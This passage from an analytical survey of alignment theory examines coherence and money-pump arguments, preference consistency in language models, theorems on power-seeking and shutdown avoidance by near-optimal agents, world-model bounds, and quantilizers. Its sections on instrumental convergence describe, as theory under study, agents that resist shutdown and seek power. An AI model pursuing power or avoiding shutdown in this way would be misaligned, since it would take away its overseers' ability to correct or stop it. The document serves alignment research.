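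Appel and Kosoy's learning method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits, on average, when the market's predictions fall outside what that hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This prevents any bettor from profiting reliably for long, which limits both kinds of error. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, the total squared prediction error is at most log 40,000, or about 10.6. This is close to what ordinary Bayesian learning achieves, so allowing incomplete hypotheses adds little prediction error.

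These hypotheses weaken the bounds more in decision problems. Appel and Kosoy extend the decision-estimation coefficient to them, but their upper and lower bounds on regret no longer nearly match. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). After a million rounds, with constants ignored, the upper bound is about 32,000 and the lower bound is 1,000. The bounds still determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1.

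For processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H · √(S³AT) after T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a constant of 1, the bound falls to an average of 0.1 per episode after about 320 million episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After adjusting for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, or 5 billion in this example. Appel and Kosoy also improve on *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which covers problems where a list of Z numbers specifies each hypothesis, by reducing the bound's growth from Z² to Z.

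These results don't remove the need for help with traps, because each episode starts from the same initial state, so a mistake in one episode doesn't trap the agent in the next. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, and it remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

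## Do capable agents approach expected-utility maximization, and how fast

A regret bound describes a particular learning algorithm. The claim that capable agents approach expected-utility maximization covers agents of any design, so there is no specific algorithm to analyse. The main argument for the claim is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing money.

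### Three fruits and 18 cents

AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and would pay 10 cents to swap it for a quince, 5 cents to swap a quince for a pear, and 3 cents to swap a pear for an apple. If a trader offers these swaps in turn, the agent ends up with an apple again and 18 cents less, and its preferences give it no reason to refuse another round.

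A utility function assigns one number to each fruit, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. An expected-utility maximizer therefore can't be led through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off. According to the argument, capable agents will not throw away what they value, so they will come to behave like expected-utility maximizers.

As a limit argument, this includes none of the quantities needed to calculate a rate. The loss per round could be 18 cents or a thousandth of a cent. The trader may never turn up, or the agent may catch on after one round. An agent that handles $1,000 a day and loses 18 cents to the trader once a year loses about one part in two million of what it handles. A fault that small would barely affect training that rewards profit, and the argument gives no estimate of how long training would take to remove it.

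An agent may also never become free of faults. *Thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* considers a computable agent whose beliefs converge to a perfectly coherent but uncomputable ideal. Each vulnerability eventually disappears, but the agent has some vulnerability at every finite time, so the convergence is pointwise but not uniform.

### Do the theorems lead to expected utility at all?

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a creature's random twitching maximizes a function that rewards twitching in exactly that way, and the fruit trader's victim might value the act of trading. The claim that an agent maximizes utility has content only if we first fix what utility may depend on, such as the fruit and money the agent ends up with.

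The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he looks up the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds none which proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

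- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one it prefers.
- **Continuity:** no option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

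The theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, because they show that someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. But those arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not settle it. This is called a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference, which any extra dollar would break. An agent with this gap might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, leaving it strictly worse off than when it started.

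The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the coming trades, and it can plan backward from the last one.

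Critics replied that a trader can money-pump an agent with incomplete preferences by offering swaps between options it doesn't rank, since it has no preference against making them. The policy answers this by giving the agent a reason to refuse. Others replied that the theorems are real and do constrain agents, which Thornley doesn't dispute. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book offers money pumps for all four conditions, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

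Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, but his policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down and foresee its trades. In the egg example, its choices also match those of an agent that simply ranks the album at or above the egg, so an observer might not notice the gap in its preferences. Still, an agent can be safe from money pumps without a utility function, so a proof that exploitable behaviour disappears quickly would not show that agents approach expected-utility maximization quickly.

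### Measuring the distance

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, only as a yes-or-no test, because the size of the loss depends on how many bets are made. Suppose a bookmaker pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The pair costs $1.20 and pays back $1, a certain loss of 20 cents. With a thousand pairs, the loss is $200, though the bookmaker's beliefs are the same.

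*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) turns the test into a measure of distance from coherence by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is 0.1 if we divide by the sum of the two $1 stakes, and 0.2 if we divide by the largest stake alone. The paper considers six such measures, so a figure for incoherence means little unless we know which measure was used.

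Economists have similar measures for preferences. Here are a shopper's purchases in two weeks:

| Week | Apples, per kg | Pears, per kg | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 kg of apples | $10 | $9.50 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 3 kg of apples, 3.5 kg of pears | $10 | $5 |

Each week the shopper rejects the other basket even though it is cheaper. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit is consistent with both choices.

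*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index, the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two baskets. A trader who buys the baskets in the weeks when they are cheap, for $9.50 and $5, and sells them to the shopper for $10 each makes $5.50, or 27.5% of the $20 spent.

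Afriat's efficiency index measures how far we must shrink the shopper's budgets before the contradiction disappears. If we count the first week's $10 as slightly less than $9.50, the shopper could not have afforded the mixed basket, so the choice of apples no longer conflicts with anything. The index is therefore 0.95, which suggests 5% waste. It depends only on the link in the cycle that the smallest budget cut would break, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which Afriat's index shows no violation but the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

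They also applied their index to two years of supermarket records. Of 494 households, 396 made inconsistent purchases at some point. The typical violation was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of $213 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could account for it. The trader who would profit from these inconsistencies is fictional, so agents can remain exploitable for a long time without anyone exploiting them.

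Both indices have practical faults. Twenty-six purchases allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that the mean and median money pump index are computationally hard to find. Andrews (2026) adds in *Revealed Rationality* that money pump indices can jump after a tiny change in what someone buys. He also cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index, better than human subjects. The test involved only two goods and few budgets, which gave the model little opportunity to be inconsistent.

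### Is it always better to be closer?

Even when we can measure an agent's distance from coherence, a smaller distance is not necessarily an improvement. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel asks why imperfect thinkers should want to be less incoherent if they will never be fully coherent. She answers that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some move toward coherence is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less open to Dutch books. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek argues that Staffel's strategy needs only a small adjustment.

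The guarantee covers only some moves toward coherence, and others can make an agent much less accurate. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, the bookmaker's 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain give a total of 0.52 whatever the weather. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 also achieves perfect coherence, but it raises the total to 1.62 if it stays dry.

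Theorems about the behavior of optimal agents, such as power-seeking, do not by themselves imply that an agent halfway to optimal is half as dangerous.

### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made the models pick between two outcomes at a time, showing each pair in both orders, and then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility plus random noise.

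The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. The value models assigned to a gamble also came closer to the average value of its outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

This is evidence of a trend, but a substantial gap remains. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so if 1% of them were cyclic, there would still be about 200,000 cycles for a trader to find.

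Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) got a less favourable result from a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the same set and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, forming 100 ladders of seven rungs. They then had models compare every rung with 30 unrelated statements. A model should prefer a higher rung to a given statement at least as often as it prefers a lower rung to that statement. On average, only 59.5% of the ladder-and-statement combinations met this condition at every rung, although the models ordered the rungs correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly with each other.

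Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size did not predict coherence, but reasoning before answering helped:

| Model | Consistent ladders, no reasoning | Consistent ladders, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A ladder fails if any of its six steps dips even slightly, so if each step independently went the right way 92% of the time, about 60% of ladders would pass. The test can also be too lenient, because a flat ladder passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and its choices changed little from rung to rung.

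Both studies rely on what models say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the task they chose. On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, which by itself produces cycles when the order is random. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and only −0.25 on workplace tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the same tendency would have looked like indifference in their data.

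Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer to keep position-biased models in the analysis, because cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. This is reasonable for measuring how coherent today's models are, but less reasonable for predicting stronger models, because the trend may fade once models stop favouring a position.

Even consistent preferences may not guide behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices, but offering the models outcomes they preferred did not reliably improve their work. Models can also violate other consistency conditions even when their preferences are rarely cyclic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested models on choices between investments and found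 transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000, but the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change how one chooses between the original ones.

### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models and in nearly all cases rejected the hypothesis that the remaining cycles are noise around a single ranking, which better models would gradually remove. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

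They suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent. Suppose a model draws one of these at random:

- apple, pear, quince
- pear, quince, apple
- quince, apple, pear

Suppose a model chooses by picking one of three rankings at random, each equally likely: apple, pear, quince; pear, quince, apple; or quince, apple, pear. It then picks apple over pear, pear over quince and quince over apple two-thirds of the time each. A mixture of rankings often predicted real models' choices better than a single ranking did, and the estimated number of rankings varied from one to about five.

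A trader could exploit this if the model draws a new ranking at each trade, because the fruit pump then works on average. If the model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, the pump fails, but the model still doesn't approach a single utility function across conversations.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's mistakes are consistent. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

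error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors average to zero scores 1.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, the share of error that was inconsistent grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Even on a single question, longer-than-usual answers had more inconsistent errors at similar accuracy. As Qwen3 models got larger, that share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

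In a further experiment, small networks of different sizes were trained to imitate an algorithm that descends toward a function's minimum. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so in effect they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The ratio they measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it is not enough to support this conclusion. Suppose a model's answers are off by 2 on average with a variance of 1. Its error (squared bias plus variance) is 5, and its error-incoherence is 20%. A better model is off by 0.5 on average with a variance of 0.75. Its error is 1 and its error-incoherence is 75%, although its answers vary less than the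 first model's.

The tasks also had known right answers and, as the paper acknowledges, no meaningful flaw in the training goal. If a flawed goal adds a bias that does not shrink with capability, that bias will dominate once the other errors are gone. Averaging several answers reduces variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

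These results are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a hard physics problem.

### Why there is no rate yet

Estimating a convergence rate requires a measure of distance from the ideal that is zero at the ideal, applied to comparable systems of several sizes. For probabilities, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, come closest to meeting this requirement. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit per dollar of total stakes that someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. The same measure gave 0.1 for the bookmaker.

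In one case, a model assigned two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but assigned the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Betting a third of a dollar on each range and a third against the combined range earns 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

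But the 15 models differ in much more than size, so we can't extrapolate a trend with size from these figures. Each figure also applies only to the questions asked. Adding questions can never lower the measure, and asking about two stocks together raised it. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. So even if a model scores low on one set of questions, a trader might extract more from it with another set.

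## Do power-seeking and world-model theorems hold for agents that are only nearly optimal

The best-known theorem about power-seeking in AI describes agents that act exactly optimally, which no real agent does in a complex environment. It grew out of an informal argument by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

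### A fork with three endings

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path ends in shutdown. The right path leads to a junction, where the agent can go to a workshop or a library and stay there forever. A reward function assigns each place a reward per step. If the agent maximizes its average reward over infinite time, only where it ends up matters.

Let the rewards for the three endings be 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the two rooms gets it in the other four, so an optimal agent goes right for four of the six reward functions. With 999 rooms on the right and 1,000 different rewards, it would choose shutdown for only one in a thousand of the possible orders.

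Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, if the endings on one side include a copy of those on the other, then at least as many ways of shuffling a reward function over the states favour the larger side as favour the smaller. They measure a state's power by the best reward an agent could go on to get from there, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

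The theorem requires a Markov decision process with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The shutdown result also requires that the agent care only about its long-run average reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares shutdown with the junction and is equally likely to prefer either.

"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, so the theorem gives no probability that training will produce one of them. Turner and colleagues point out that developers try to choose good reward functions and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to extend to such policies. But the theorem includes no measure of capability, so it gives no rate at which an improving agent would approach optimal behaviour.

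Even an optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that leads to the state with more power. In one example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

### What a small shortfall can change

Suppose a nearly optimal agent at the fork always gets an average reward within ε of the best available, and each ending's reward is again random between 0 and 1. The agent has to go right only if one of the rooms gives a reward more than ε above shutdown's. With ε = 0.1, it has to go right for 57% of reward functions and left for 24%, and it may do either for the remaining 19%. An exactly optimal agent goes right for 67% and left for 33%.

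When ε is above about 0.17, fewer than half of the reward functions force the agent to go right. The result is more robust with 999 rooms, where about 90% of reward functions still force the agent to go right at ε = 0.1.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that if an agent's reward is within ε of the best possible from every state, then each state's power for that agent is at most ε lower than for an optimal one. So if one state has more power than another by more than ε for an optimal agent, it also has more power for the nearly optimal agent. At the fork, the junction has 1/6 more power than shutdown, so their order is preserved for any ε below 1/6.

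The condition has to hold in every state, which good overall performance doesn't guarantee. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two endings on the left and three on the right. On the right, the agent has 10^(10^10) actions. One leads to the first ending, one to the second, and all the others to the third. An optimal agent goes right for three-fifths of reward functions. An agent that hasn't found the actions leading to the first two endings can reach only one ending on the right, so it goes right for a third of reward functions.

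Yet this agent's average reward is 3/4, only 1/12 below the optimal agent's 5/6. The shortfall is larger in the right-hand state, where this agent averages 1/2 and an optimal agent could average 3/4. An agent can therefore be close to optimal on average and still have the opposite tendency to an optimal agent.

### Replacing exact optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the optimality requirement. It covers procedures whose choice depends on a parameter, where changing the parameter can move the choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. One example is a rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule has no goals or intelligence, but it picks B for five of the six numbers.

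This result needs no convergence rate because it doesn't require anything to approach optimality. The number it gives is a share of parameter settings, which can differ from how often training produces those settings. For example, if 99% of the time training produced the setting 1, the rule would almost always pick A.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár ask which goals an agent could have learned, given the rewards it received in training. They consider an agent in a situation it did not meet in training, where it can either shut down and collect a reward once or go to a state where it collects a reward at every step.

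Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 1 once, the other state gives 0.001 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying on then gives a discounted total of 0.1, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down gives 0.001 and staying on gives 100. Neither state came up in training, so both reward functions fit the training data equally well. The swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, but many that favour staying on still do so after the swap.

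This argument yields a condition on the discount factor. If the rewarding state is ten steps further away than shutdown, a reward of 1 per step there is worth about 3.5 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.54 at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8, a single reward of 1 for shutting down is worth more, so the swap may fail. The result does not give an amount of training after which the agent will avoid shutdown, and its count of reward functions is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit.

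*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with agents that do not seek power and examines how stable this property is. We can derive a simple bound for small changes of policy. If an agent's versions before and after an update act differently with probability at most η in any situation, they act differently at some point in T steps with probability at most Tη. If the old version fails to shut down in 0.1% of 1,000-step runs and η is 0.00001, the new one fails in at most 1.1%. The bound becomes vacuous at 100,000 steps, where Tη reaches 1.

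There is no such guarantee when the reward changes slightly and the agent is optimized again. If shutdown gives a reward of 0.500 and the best room gives 0.499, an optimal agent always shuts down. If the room's reward rises to 0.501, an optimal agent never shuts down.

### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent if it had it from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He rejects the reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence, since a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and we are supposed to know nothing about what this agent wants.

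He then asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to choose either. With more acts, or a series of choices, he finds biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and having more choices later. He does not find a general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement.

The biases can be small. Suppose an agent has three acts, one with a certain outcome and two that each use a fair coin toss to decide between two other outcomes. If we draw its desire for every outcome independently from the same normal distribution, it picks the certain act 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% if there were no bias. The bias arises because the value of a risky act is the average of two desires, and averages are less often extreme than single desires. If each risky act instead spread its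 chances evenly over 100 outcomes, the agent would pick the certain act about 48% of the time.

These percentages depend on how we distribute probability over desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by arguing that the possibility of human override disadvantages an agent whatever its goals. It establishes the direction of the incentive without any distribution over goals, but concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude is not a prediction.

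Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries (sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes) it could bring about from there. His agents maximize expected utility, and their utility functions are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first than the second, though not certain to. If the first extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

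If we compare positions by how wide a range they offer, regardless of which outcomes are in it, Tarsney proves only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one. In his example, going up gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so the two directions are equally likely even though going down offers more options.

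Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will accept some risk or loss to get a better position, and that they cover idealized versions of survival, gathering information and acquiring resources. The reply is fair, but even a result that holds with probability 1 doesn't establish how much risk or loss agents would accept. Suppose a weak position gives each of three outcomes a chance of exactly 1/3, and a stronger one lets the agent choose any chances of at least 0.33 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent picks the stronger position. But it can raise the chance of its favourite outcome only to 0.34, so none of these agents would accept a 2% risk of their worst outcome to get the stronger position.

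Tarsney also argues that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. In many situations, the options can't be ranked by any notion of power that random agents tend to pursue. He expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That fits his framework, because an agent that could bring about almost any lottery has nearly everything that other positions offer.

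Other critics examine what the argument for catastrophe needs besides a tendency to seek power. Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent reach its goals from what it will pursue (*What power seeking theorems do not show*). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals, so one would have to show that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to support the claim that agents will catastrophically resist shutdown.

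### World models with an error bound

Theorems about world models allow for imperfect agents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low enough regret across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice among such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if it achieves every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let p be the probability that some action in some state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to work out an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

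|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. A robot can succeed in two ways: it can press a red button and then see the door open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then see it open more than 30 times. An optimal robot presses the button for the likelier result. If we repeat the choice with 31, 32 and so on in place of 30, the number at which the robot switches buttons shows roughly the opening rate implied by its choices. A robot with a positive failure rate may switch somewhat early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound. A hundred pulls correspond to a depth of 201.

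For a transition with p = 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of at most 10% on goals of depth 1,001 must encode p to within 0.024. For an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals of depth 11, the bound is 0.71, which is vacuous because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 from the truth. For this p, the bound is informative only if (n − 1)(1 − δ) is greater than 2. The second agent would match the first agent's bound if its 90% failure rate held up to a depth of 9,001.

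Guaranteeing that an agent has learned about a rare event requires much longer goals. If p is one in a million, the first agent's bound is about 47 in a million, which still allows a model in which the event never happens. To exclude that model, the bound must be smaller than p, which requires a depth of about 2.2 million at δ = 0.1. An agent could therefore be very good at long tasks without having learned about a rare accident.

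At n = 1 the formula gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no bound exists for agents concerned only with the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its target, but not the probability that it will. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with questions of depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 300. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents' own models were that inaccurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee, yet the method still worked on average. But these agents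 planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to exist, which is weaker evidence about agents without one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons succeeds at least half as often as an optimal one, yet its choices reveal nothing. For p = 0.5 and a depth of 1,001, the new bound is 0.032 at δ = 0.1 and 0.070 at δ = 0.49.

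Cifuentes also proves a faster rate for deterministic agents, of order log n/n, using simpler goals. With constants included, this bound for an optimal agent is smaller than the original only at depths above about 1,400.

Both papers assume that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes traps. Their goals have no deadline, because the agent only has to reach each state eventually. Cifuentes extends his result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. In these environments, moving at random is optimal for the goals in the proof, however long it takes. He warns that the result may become false if slow success counts for less. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

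### What each argument would need

A world-model bound becomes usable once someone has established the agent's failure rate on the goals in the proof, about n of them for each transition. Power-seeking has no comparable measure. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses one candidate, the "instrumental rate", to study training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3. A second model scores OLMo-3's responses to six types of task from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent goals, and the instrumental rate is the share of responses that score at least 0.5. This rate could reveal a trend over training, but it measures what OLMo-3 writes and depends on the model that does the scoring.

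The table also includes the coherence and AIXI arguments from earlier sections.

| Argument | Ideal assumed | Bound supplied? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown | An exactly optimal policy | No, only a count of reward functions | The shortfall in each state, and which rewards training produces |
| Retargetable decision makers tend toward the larger set of outcomes | A choice that follows a parameter; no optimality | A share of parameter settings | How often training produces each setting |
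| Trained agents avoid shutdown in new situations | A learned goal that fits the training rewards | A condition on the discount factor | How far ahead the agent plans, and which goals training favours |
| An agent that accepts shutdown still does after a small update | Two policies that rarely act differently | Yes: steps times the chance of a difference per step | The largest difference in behaviour, including in unfamiliar situations |
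| Random agents choose positions with more power | An expected-utility maximizer with random utilities | A probability, but no size of gain | What the agent will give up for more options |
| Agents that succeed at long goals encode a world model | A failure rate of at most δ up to depth n, with no deadlines | Yes, with constants | The worst failure rate at each depth |
| Capable agents become coherent | An expected-utility maximizer | No | Distance from coherence in comparable models of several sizes |
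| Capable agents come to act like AIXI | Unlimited computation and a choice of machine | No | Distance from AIXI's behaviour as computation grows |

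## Alignment methods with bounds on how hard a proxy is optimized

Some alignment methods avoid questions about optimal agents by limiting how hard a system may optimize a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what its designers want. They set this limit relative to a reference policy, such as a language model before reward training or a record of what people do. Many of the resulting bounds hold at every finite size, so they don't require a rate of convergence. They do depend on how safe the reference policy is and how the proxy's errors are distributed.

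### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks a random action from the best few percent of what the reference policy might do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to an expected-utility maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

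Let p(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from that part in the original proportions. An action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely, and the rest become impossible. Its probability of taking any action, P(a), is therefore at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost that is never negative, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

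Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This holds for every non-negative cost function, including those that measure harms nobody has thought of.

If the reference policy causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 1,000,000 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A maximizer has no such bound, because it always takes the catastrophic action if that action has the highest proxy reward.

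No other policy that satisfies the inequality for every cost has a higher average proxy reward. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, a cost that fell only on that action would violate the inequality. Multiplying the probabilities of the top actions by 1/q until they add up to 1 therefore gives the highest average proxy reward possible.

The bound depends on how safe the reference policy is. If that policy causes a catastrophe 1% of the time, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100%, which gives no guarantee. The quantilizer can reach 100% if the harmful actions are the ones with the highest proxy rewards.

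Repeated choices weaken the bound too. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and the reference policy takes each step independently with probability 1%, so it completes the plan one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 might complete the plan every time. Quantilizing whole plans limits the increase in that probability to a factor of 100, but the system must sample and rank whole plans. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms at each step, choosing the steps separately also raises expected harm by at most a factor of 100.

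### Hidden benefits and hidden costs

The requirement that costs are never negative is restrictive. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, so that the true reward never exceeds the proxy, and it averages at least −k under the reference policy, then the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q.

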